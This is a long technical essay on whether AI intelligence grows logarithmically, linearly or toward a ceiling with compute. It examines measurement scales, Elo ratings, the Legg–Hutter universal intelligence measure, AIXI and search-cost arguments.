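# Does Intelligence Grow Logarithmically or Linearly with Compute?

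## What is being claimed, and on what scale?

Compute is the number of elementary operations a computer performs on a task. AI developers have increased it rapidly. According to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train its language model GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times more at each step. Each model was noticeably better than the one before. People who accept all of this still disagree about how intelligence grows with compute. Some think it grows logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement. Others think it grows in proportion to compute, and still others expect it to level off. Much of the disagreement comes from how intelligence is measured, because the same series of systems can produce all three curves under different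 measures.

### The rival claims

The best-known statement of the logarithmic view comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the essay *Three Observations*, of February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources Altman had in mind were chiefly training compute, data, and the compute that a model uses when it answers. The essay gives no unit of intelligence. It does say that the gains appear continuous and predictable however much one spends, so Altman was describing growth that gets ever more expensive and never stops. (What the extra intelligence is worth is a separate matter, on which Altman was far more bullish.)

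Readers sometimes get the logarithmic claim backwards. In *OpenAI CEO*, a message to an internet discussion list, Clark (2025) wrote that the logarithm means a small increase in computing power leads to a big increase in intelligence. Two other members replied that a steady rise in intelligence instead takes an exponential rise in computing power, and Clark withdrew the paraphrase the same day.

*Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's researchers cited a belief held by Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, that ten times the training compute doubles a model's "intelligence". If this holds for each further tenfold increase, a thousand times the compute gives eight times the intelligence. Under Altman's rule, the same thousandfold increase gives three equal steps. Comparing the two gains requires defining the size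 of a step and the zero point of the intelligence scale.

People seldom state as an explicit law that ability is proportional to compute, but they more often assume it when reasoning about capacity. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post, Altman imagined that ten gigawatts of compute might let AI work out a cure for cancer or provide a tutor for every student on earth, and that a shortage would force a choice between them. In that picture, twice the compute does twice the work. This can be true even if the quality of one model grows logarithmically with compute, because the total work of many copies is a different quantity. An argument that moves from one quantity to the other also changes which growth curve applies.

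Another claim is that progress has levelled off. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, recounts how headlines in the autumn of 2024 declared that scaling was dead. OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 disappointed many users in February 2025, and GPT-5 then used less compute in its main training phase than GPT-4.5 had. The article explains this as a pause. OpenAI lacked the chips for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would have occupied about half of its processors for three months, and its researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Later evidence supports that explanation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, shows the prediction error of the company's models falling steeply during 2026.

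A ceiling might still exist much further up. The LessWrong forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* guesses that the most compute anyone could extract from the solar system is around 25 orders of magnitude above today's stock of AI processors, which is only about 25 more tenfold steps on a logarithmic scale.

All these claims go beyond what anyone has measured directly. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that a model's error rate falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. They argue that experiments can refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because the strong one makes no exact prediction about which abilities will emerge or when. They partly attribute this difficulty to the lack of good measures of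 cognitive ability in algorithms. Altman's and Musk's rules also lack a good measure of what they call "intelligence".

### Which compute?

Training compute builds a model, and inference compute runs it. For years most of the growth was in training compute, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes a shift towards using more inference compute, which also improves the answers. Memory, a third resource, is the storage a system can use, such as a network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or its working context (the text it can take into account at once). A system can have a lot of one resource and little of another.

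The curve depends on whether "compute" means the compute used to train a model or the compute used to run it. Under a common recipe, developers enlarge the network and its training data in proportion, so training compute rises with the square of the network's size, while the compute needed to produce each word rises in proportion to its size. A model that uses ten times as much compute per word therefore takes a hundred times as much compute to train. If ability grows with the logarithm of training compute, it also grows with the logarithm of compute per word, with twice the slope. If ability is proportional to training compute, it grows with the square of compute per word, so the claim that ability is "linear in compute" is incomplete unless it specifies which compute is meant.

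Researchers also account for better methods by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from the research group Epoch AI, which equates an innovation with the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without it. Forethought cites Epoch's estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying these estimates gives growth in effective compute of about twelvefold a year.

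Forethought attributes about 40% of that gain to algorithms, a figure that assumes a logarithmic scale. Factors of 4 and 3 multiply to give 12, so neither has a natural share of the total. Their base-10 logarithms, 0.60 and 0.48, add up to 1.08, and algorithms account for 0.48 of that. On this scale, a threefold gain in efficiency moves every model, large or small, up by 0.48. This shifts the curve without changing its shape, which is why Forethought denies that this kind of algorithmic progress has improved the way AI scales.

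### The shapes of growth

Here C is compute and y is the number used to measure ability. Logarithmic growth has the form y = a + b log₁₀ C, so each tenfold increase in compute adds b to y. Linear growth has the form y = a + bC, so each added unit of compute adds b, and when a is zero the growth is proportional. A power law has the form y = aCᵏ, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies y by 10ᵏ. When k is 1, the power law is proportional growth. Musk's rule needs k ≈ 0.30, because 10 to the power 0.30 is about 2. A bounded measure, such as a percentage score, cannot exceed its maximum however much compute is added.

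Growth can have diminishing returns without having a ceiling. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 units of compute to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, but the total still grows without limit. A power law with an exponent between 0 and 1 also has diminishing returns, yet it eventually overtakes any logarithmic curve.

These differences are hard to see on graphs that plot progress against time, because compute has grown exponentially. If compute quadruples every year, Altman's rule gives a steady 0.6 of a step a year, Musk's gives growth of about 52% a year, and proportionality gives a quadrupling. A straight line over time can therefore mean that intelligence grows logarithmically with compute. Forethought raises a similar problem with a chart that OpenAI published with its model o1, where accuracy on mathematics problems rises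 in a straight line but the compute axis runs in powers of ten. OpenAI presented the line as smooth improvement, which fits the chart. So does Forethought's reading that equal gains require exponentially more compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

### Temperature and the types of scale

Psychologists had this argument long before language models existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be transformed without losing information.

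An ordinal scale records only order. The standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, which would work just as well after any monotonic transformation, meaning a relabelling that keeps the order. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, and you can multiply all values by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so you can only multiply the values by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres.

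Temperature shows why the distinction matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1. Equal differences in Celsius, however, remain equal in Fahrenheit. The steps from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius and from 60 to 90 are both 54 degrees in Fahrenheit.

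It took work to establish even that degrees of temperature are equal steps. Thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and the ratio between those rates changes, so two rises in temperature can be equal on one thermometer and unequal on another. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose one as the standard. Realists about measurement object that pure convention would not explain why scientists work to reduce error or why separate procedures so often converge on the same values. They have a good case for temperature, because thermodynamics connected it with the motion of particles and so gave physicists grounds for their choice of scale.

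Gustav Fechner's law of sensation, from 1860, had no such support. Fechner measured the smallest differences in a stimulus that people could notice, and assumed that each was an equal increment of sensation. On that assumption, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that nobody can join sensations together as one lays rods end to end, and that the experiments had established only an order. Fechner's logarithm therefore depended on his assumption about equal steps as well as on real measurements. Altman's logarithm also depends on such an assumption until someone says what makes two steps of intelligence equal.

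Stevens wrote that psychologists measure intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. An ordinal scale is enough to claim that more compute makes a model more capable. A claim of logarithmic growth requires an interval scale. Musk's claim of doubling and claims of strict proportionality require a ratio scale, which has a true zero. If further compute stopped improving intelligence altogether, this would show even on an ordinal scale, but stretching the upper part of the scale can make a mere slowdown disappear.

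### Four players and three curves

Games offer a clean case because wins and losses are unambiguous and there are standard statistical ways to turn them into numbers. The Bradley–Terry model gives every player a positive strength. A player of strength s has odds of s to t against an opponent of strength t, and so wins with probability s / (s + t). An Elo rating, used in chess, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, plus a constant, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

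Suppose four game-playing programs have 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, and their games never end in draws. Assume also that each program's strength equals its compute, which may not hold for real programs. The constant is set so that the weakest program has an Elo of 0.

| Compute | Bradley–Terry strength | Elo | Win rate against an opponent of strength 10 | Win rate against an opponent of strength 1,000 |
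|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 400 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 800 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 99% | 50% |

Plotted against compute on an ordinary axis, strength follows a straight line, Elo follows a logarithmic curve, and the win rate against the weaker opponent levels off towards 100%. In the last step, from 100 units of compute to 1,000, strength grows tenfold, Elo rises by 400 points, as it did in every earlier step, and the win rate rises by only eight percentage points. These numbers all describe the same games, though someone who saw only the win rate might wonder whether progress was over. Anyone who knows the opponent's strength can work out each number from either of the others.

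The choice of opponent also matters, because the same programs that appear to plateau on an easy test appear to take off on a hard one. Against the player of strength 1,000, the first three programs hardly ever win and the fourth wins half its games. Over the lower part of that range, the win rate is almost exactly proportional to compute, although it has the same ceiling as before.

### Reasons for choosing a scale

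A claim about the shape of growth therefore needs a reason, independent of the curve, to prefer one scale over others. The post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* tries to give one. It accepts that any monotonic transformation of a valid measure is also valid, but argues that the logarithm gives a simpler description. Success on a test, plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, follows a symmetrical S-curve, and the curves for different tests have fairly similar widths. On a linear compute axis, the curves are lopsided and their widths vary enormously.

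The four players show the same pattern. Against any opponent, a program goes from winning 10% of its games to winning 90% when its compute increases 81-fold. On a logarithmic axis, that range has the same width for every opponent. On a linear axis, it is about 89 units wide when the opponent has strength 10 and about 8,900 when the opponent has strength 1,000. This makes the logarithm of compute a convenient axis, but the regular S-curves on it aren't evidence against the linear description, because strength in this example is proportional to compute by construction. They also don't show whether equal distances along the logarithmic axis are equal amounts of intelligence.

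A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving, because people design tests that current models neither fail nor pass completely. The author replied that the curves have similar widths on the logarithmic axis. This is a fair point about how regular the curves are, but it doesn't settle how much improvement a step represents.

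OpenAI gives another kind of reason for proposing perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. New abilities have repeatedly appeared as perplexity fell, so it is worth tracking even though it corresponds to no task that anyone cares about. Perplexity has a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is. OpenAI expects the measured gains to shrink near the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. That may well be right, but calling the leaps larger requires a second scale, which OpenAI does not define.

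## What does the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence say about more compute?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this idea into a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, a single number, which they called its universal intelligence. Unlike an IQ score, this number doesn't depend on how anyone else performs, so it is an obvious scale for studying how intelligence grows with compute.

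### From an idea to a formula

The agent, π, is the system being tested, and the environment, μ, is the world it acts in. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every round, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that learns will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format.

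V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Researchers often discount later rewards to keep the total finite, but a fixed discount rate also determines how far ahead an agent needs to plan. If each step's reward counts 5% less than the one before, the agent needs to plan about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix this horizon, so they included only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.

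Their "wide range" includes every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, even those with random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

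Legg and Hutter measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition specifies a fixed computer, called the reference machine. No algorithm can calculate K for every object.

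Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is the weighted sum of its results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter worked out how a few agents would score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. An agent that also remembers its previous move would score higher still, as would one that plans two steps ahead instead of one.

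### A ceiling, and no place for compute

No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. An agent's expected reward in any environment is also at most 1, so its overall score cannot exceed 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that in its version of the measure no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give the maximum reward forever whatever the agent does, and others give none. Universal intelligence therefore has a ceiling slightly below 1.

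AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI because it needs exact values of K, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. Leike and Hutter prove this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. Their proof uses an agent with a lookup table that stores what AIXI would do in the first k steps. After that, the agent can do anything, because the remaining rewards barely affect its score.

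The lookup table is a curious case for anyone who expects intelligence to track compute, because an agent that uses it does almost no computing. It relies on memory. Suppose there are two possible signals from the environment at each step and each step counts 10% less than the one before. Covering one more step then doubles the table and cuts the largest possible gap to AIXI by 10%, so the gap shrinks as a power of memory, with an exponent of about −0.15. (Filling in the table would require knowing AIXI's choices, which is the part that nobody can do.)

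Compute does not appear in the formula. The symbol π stands only for what an agent does, so two agents that always choose the same actions have the same score even if one uses a million times as many operations. Legg and Hutter left compute out on purpose. Several earlier definitions had described intelligence as making good use of limited resources, but Legg and Hutter considered that addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that real agents face limits in any case, so a definition need not mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity and a goal for engineers.

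A formula like this doesn't imply any growth curve without an assumption about how agents turn compute into better actions. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the measure as smooth in compute "given ideal algorithms", though the abilities of actual systems may be jagged. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and conclude that capabilities might then grow linearly over time, exponentially, or anywhere in between. Because effective compute itself grows exponentially, that range includes both logarithmic and linear growth with compute. They must mean capability in a looser sense than the Legg–Hutter score, because the score has a ceiling and cannot keep growing in either way.

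Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI learns from scratch, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure together. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. On that reading, training compute is part of the compute the agent uses to find good actions.

### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers what happens when extra compute only makes things faster. If an agent and its environment speed up equally, they interact exactly as before, and only an outside clock would show a difference. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to what any agent can extract from a given amount of information. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more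 information for each decision but less time to process it.

Hutter then imagines two programs that always give the same answers, one sooner than the other, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. He leaves the question open and says that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The formula gives both programs the same score because its environments do not change until the agent acts. In a world that keeps changing while the agent computes, an answer may come too late to count, and the slower program then behaves differently and can lose reward.

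More compute raises the score only if it changes the agent's choices. Many AI methods are anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and tend to give better answers the longer they run. A chess program, for example, may find a better move in ten minutes than in one. But once a program plays perfectly, more searching cannot improve its results. Programs easily reach this limit in noughts and crosses. Chess has the same limit, but finding perfect play by searching to the end of every game is far beyond any practical computer, so the limit makes little difference to chess players.

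### The price of trying every program

One simple assumption about how agents use compute is that they search for good programs by brute force. The classic method is Levin search. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains it with two algorithms that solve the same problem, when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed and taking the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs, giving each program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the time. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds the solution after roughly 2^l × t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a slowdown factor of 2^(l+1) for a version that runs the programs in turn, and attributes the method's limited practical use to this huge factor.

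Levin search suits problems whose solutions are easy to check. An agent in an unknown environment has no easy way to check its actions, so Hutter designed a more elaborate scheme in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Before every action, his agent runs the programs of up to l bits, about 2^l of them, for at most t steps each. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and the agent follows the program with the highest estimate. Hutter admits only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate their reward. By his criterion, which compares these estimates, the agent does at least as well as any admissible program within the same limits. Each action takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, on top of an initial search for the proofs.

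If t is fixed, a search of C steps covers programs of up to about log₂(C/t) bits, or log₂ C if time is counted in units of t. Each doubling of compute adds one bit to that length. At one operation per program, a search using as many operations as GPT-2's training would cover programs of up to about 72 bits. GPT-4's training compute, 5,000 times larger, would raise that to about 84 bits.

The factor 2^l comes from the crudest method, running through every program, and neural networks do not learn that way. Even some fully general methods avoid it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a procedure that searches for proofs about how fast programs run, so that it can spend most of its time on a single fast one. Its slowdown factor does not grow with program length, but according to *Algorithmic Information Theory* it has an even larger fixed overhead. The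 exponential compute requirement is therefore a quite pessimistic assumption about the agent.

### A toy class of environments

Intelligence need not grow logarithmically with compute, even if the compute an agent needs doubles with each extra bit of environment complexity. A simplified calculation illustrates why. It ignores running times and assumes that an agent with compute budget C earns the full reward in every environment with a complexity of up to log₂ C bits and nothing in the others. There are n(k) environments with a complexity of k bits, each with weight 2^(−k), and the weights are scaled so that they add up to 1.

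The gap between the agent's score and the ceiling is then the total weight of all the environments that the agent cannot yet handle:

gap = Σ n(k) · 2^(−k), summed over all k greater than log₂ C

Suppose first that there are about 2^(k/2) environments at complexity k. Their combined weight is about 2^(k/2) × 2^(−k) = 2^(−k/2), which falls by about 30% with each level. The total weight beyond level log₂ C is then proportional to 2^(−(log₂ C)/2) = C^(−1/2), so quadrupling the compute halves the gap.

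Now suppose that there are about 2^k/k² environments at complexity k. Together they have a weight of about 1/k², so the weight of each level falls off much more slowly as k grows. The sum of 1/k² beyond log₂ C is roughly 1/log₂ C, so the agent has to square its compute to halve the gap.

| Compute C | Complexity reached | Gap with 2^(k/2) environments | Gap with 2^k/k² environments |
|---|---|---|---|
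| 2¹⁰ (about 10³) | 10 bits | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| 2²⁰ (about 10⁶) | 20 bits | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) | 40 bits | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) | 80 bits | about 10⁻¹⁰% | 0.8% |

The complexity that the agent can handle grows logarithmically in both cases, but the score does not, because successive bits add different amounts to it. For the score to grow logarithmically, each further bit would have to add the same amount, so every level of complexity would need the same total weight. For linear growth, each level would need twice the total weight of the one before. Either pattern can hold over a limited range of complexities, but not indefinitely, because the weights would add up to infinity.

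The score's growth therefore depends on how quickly the weights fall from one complexity level to the next, and some critics object to this weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while performance in those below 100 bits determines nearly the entire score. The second toy class has the same property, with only about 0.6% of its weight above 100 bits. An agent could keep mastering more complex environments while its score barely rose. Anyone who considers handling complexity central to intelligence will attribute this flattening to the weights rather than to the agent.

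The toy model also treats complex environments as hard and simple ones as easy, which isn't generally true. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even a program that does nothing succeeds in it. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit into a short program, but perfect play is out of reach. To account for cases like chess, some measures of difficulty count running time as well as program length.

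Even with all these assumptions, the shape of the curve depends on the scale used for the score. Hutter points out that a score I below 1 can be relabelled as 1/(1 − I), which keeps every agent in the same order but has no ceiling. A chess program whose score rises steadily towards 1 would reach infinity on the new scale within a finite time. On this scale, the score for the first toy class is √C, a power law, and the score for the second grows approximately in proportion to log C. Squaring the relabelled score makes it exactly proportional to compute for the first class.

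Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a rise of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement wherever it happens. A better argument is that the score is an expected reward, so a gain of 0.01 is the same amount of expected reward anywhere on the scale. That is a reason to treat the score as an interval scale that doesn't depend on the shape of any curve, and Altman's "log" has no comparable justification. The argument requires accepting the weights and agreeing that equal rewards matter equally. Hutter himself has a doubt about whether equal rewards matter equally, because a minute advantage might decide who survives in a society of agents close to AIXI.

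### A test with real agents

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They could not calculate K, so they used randomly generated programs as environments. Shorter programs appear more often in such a sample, so the sampling itself applies the formula's weighting. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, never read the agent's actions, or never produced output.

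Rewards ran from −100 to +100. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0. They tested five learning agents besides the random one. Freq tracks the average reward of each action. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of a standard method that learns how much reward each action brings in each situation, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures before it acts. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in that order, from Freq to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes all five scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its richer model takes longer to learn.

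Legg and Veness varied the resources of one agent, MC-AIXI, in episodes of 50,000 turns. Raising the number of futures it simulates before each action, a form of inference compute, consistently increased its AIQ. They also varied its context depth, which is closer to memory and limits how large a model of the world it can learn. Scores appeared to level off at a depth of 8, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure. They suspected that deeper contexts might help only in longer episodes, where the agent has enough experience to learn a larger model.

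They did not fit a curve to either result. The first result supports the modest claim that more search made this agent more capable, which needs only an ordinal scale. If the second result holds up, testing one resource at a time can mislead, because a shortage of experience may be why performance levels off as memory increases.

Among the 200,000 usable programs in the sample of environments, the number of programs fell exponentially with length, as in the first toy class, and almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. If an agent had to search through environments distributed like this by brute force, the gap to the ceiling would shrink as a power of compute, which is faster than 1/log C. This is only a guess, because nobody has tested such agents, and a different reference machine might have produced a different distribution of lengths.

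### The choice of reference machine

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, but this matters little for Kolmogorov complexity. Any reference machine can simulate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes any object's K by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine matters more for their measure, because a constant number of bits becomes a constant factor in the weights, which can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents and simple machines.

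Leike and Hutter showed how badly the score can depend on the weights given to environments. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. Reducing the other environments' combined share to 0.1% amounts to making their programs about ten bits longer, which is a small change in a theory that normally ignores constants.

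More generally, an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum when intelligence is measured with another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter also describe a "dogmatic" AIXI, whose reference machine makes it almost certain that departing from a given policy will bring zero reward forever. It follows that policy as long as the policy yields enough reward, so it never learns that this belief is false. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is relative to the choice of machine.

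The shape of the growth curve also depends on the choice of machine. On the heaven-and-hell machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action. Once an agent has enough compute to get that right, further compute can add at most 0.1%. A machine that lengthened every environment's description by the same number of bits would only shift the toy curves sideways, as a fixed loss of efficiency would. A machine that changes some lengths and not others can give the curves almost any rising shape.

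The most practical reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Veness picked BF for its simplicity, and it was the first and only machine they tried. Their agents ranked in a sensible order, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They count this as one data point, which is fair. The result makes it less likely that ordinary choices of machine lead to absurd rankings, at least among simple learning agents, but they did not compare the shapes of any growth curves.

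A second line of research looks for a property that would single out good reference machines. Leike and Hutter recall an attempt to rank machines by the length of the programs they need to imitate one another, which failed because it gives no stable ranking. Requiring the chosen machine to have a short translation to and from a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard must still be chosen. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a candidate. On the machines studied in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), every environment has an equally weighted mirror image in which rewards become punishments. An agent that ignores its rewards therefore cannot score well by luck, because anything it gains in one environment is cancelled by a loss in the mirror image. BF with reversed rewards works on the same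 principle. Symmetry makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but many symmetric machines remain.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* also presents the score's dependence on the machine as an advantage. One can choose a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs, and so measure something like chess intelligence. The resulting family of measures is less help in determining how intelligence in general grows with compute, since scores can grow differently under each measure.

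Other researchers have tried to repair AIXI instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can alleviate AIXI's failures under bad priors. One method is Thompson sampling, where the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter had discussed a similar remedy and warned that it can require actions that the agent itself expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. Exploration helps the agent recover from a bad prior, but the score still depends on the weights.

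*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights. It rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition, and no choice of reference machine would answer that. Legg and Hutter can reply that infinitely many environments make some weighting unavoidable, and that people reward simplicity in their own intelligence tests. This justifies favouring simple environments in general, but not halving the weight with each extra bit of description length, and the toy classes suggest that the choice of rate can matter a lot.

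Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest either restricting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, in which case AIXI would lose many of its guarantees, or giving those tasks more weight. The growth curve would then depend on which tasks people care about and how much compute those tasks need.

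## Do search and layered abstraction make a logarithm the natural scale?

Larger tasks usually need more compute, and in many searches the compute needed grows exponentially with the size of the task. A courier who can make or skip each of 20 stops has about a million possible plans to compare. With 30 stops, there are about a billion. If being more intelligent means solving larger problems of this kind, intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, because each doubling of compute lets the courier consider one more stop.

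Another argument for the logarithm starts from abstraction. A general who thinks in divisions doesn't have to think about every soldier, and each further layer of summary multiplies the number of details covered. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of details. Unlike Altman's rule, both arguments offer a unit of intelligence, which is an extra item in the problem for the search argument and an extra layer for the abstraction argument.

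### What a larger budget buys

Let n be the size of a problem and C the number of operations available. Finding the largest number in a list takes about n operations, so the largest possible n is about C. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, so the largest n is about C^(1/3). Comparing all the courier's plans takes 2ⁿ operations, so the largest n is log₂ C.

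| Cost of a problem of size n | Largest size with a million operations | Largest size with a billion operations | Effect of a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | multiplies it by 1,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | multiplies it by 10 |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 | about 30 | adds 10 |
| 2^(n²) | about 4.5 | about 5.5 | adds 1 |

The last row is for searches that must consider more possibilities at each step as they look further ahead. Someone forecasting the price of a house next year can ignore most of politics, but over ten years a change of government or a new railway line might matter. If looking n steps ahead means considering 2ⁿ possibilities at every step, the compute needed is 2^(n²), and the number of steps the search can look ahead grows more slowly than the logarithm of compute.

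The logarithm also depends on what one counts. When the budget rises from a million operations to a billion, the courier's computer can handle ten more stops, or a thousand times as many plans. Its ability is therefore proportional to compute if we count plans instead of stops. Counting stops is practical because customers want parcels delivered and don't care how many plans the computer rejected, but that doesn't make the thirtieth stop worth the same as the twentieth.

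The technology writer Ramez Naam used the search argument to deny that AI could rapidly improve itself. Naam's example was computational chemistry, where even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. If the difficulty of designing minds grows the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

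The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Gwern also noticed that Naam's model gives each generation the same amount of compute. With compute fixed, the gains shrink from one generation to the next. The compute needed for each doubling of intelligence rises steeply, but the model sets no ceiling on intelligence, so a system that can obtain more hardware can keep improving. Naam also describes minds as having an intelligence of 1 or 2, which requires a ratio scale, and the chemistry example cannot provide one.

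A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a more cautious version of Naam's case. It calls diminishing returns in designing machines, like those in chess, very plausible, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows over time like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The logarithm in this model relates intelligence to the speed of further progress, not compute to intelligence, so someone could accept the model and reject Altman's rule.

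### Two measures in bits

Some measures of difficulty and ability have a logarithm in their definition. Leonid Levin, who invented Levin search, also defined a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account. For any object x, one considers every program p that produces it and picks the one with the lowest total:

Kt(x) = minimum of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)]

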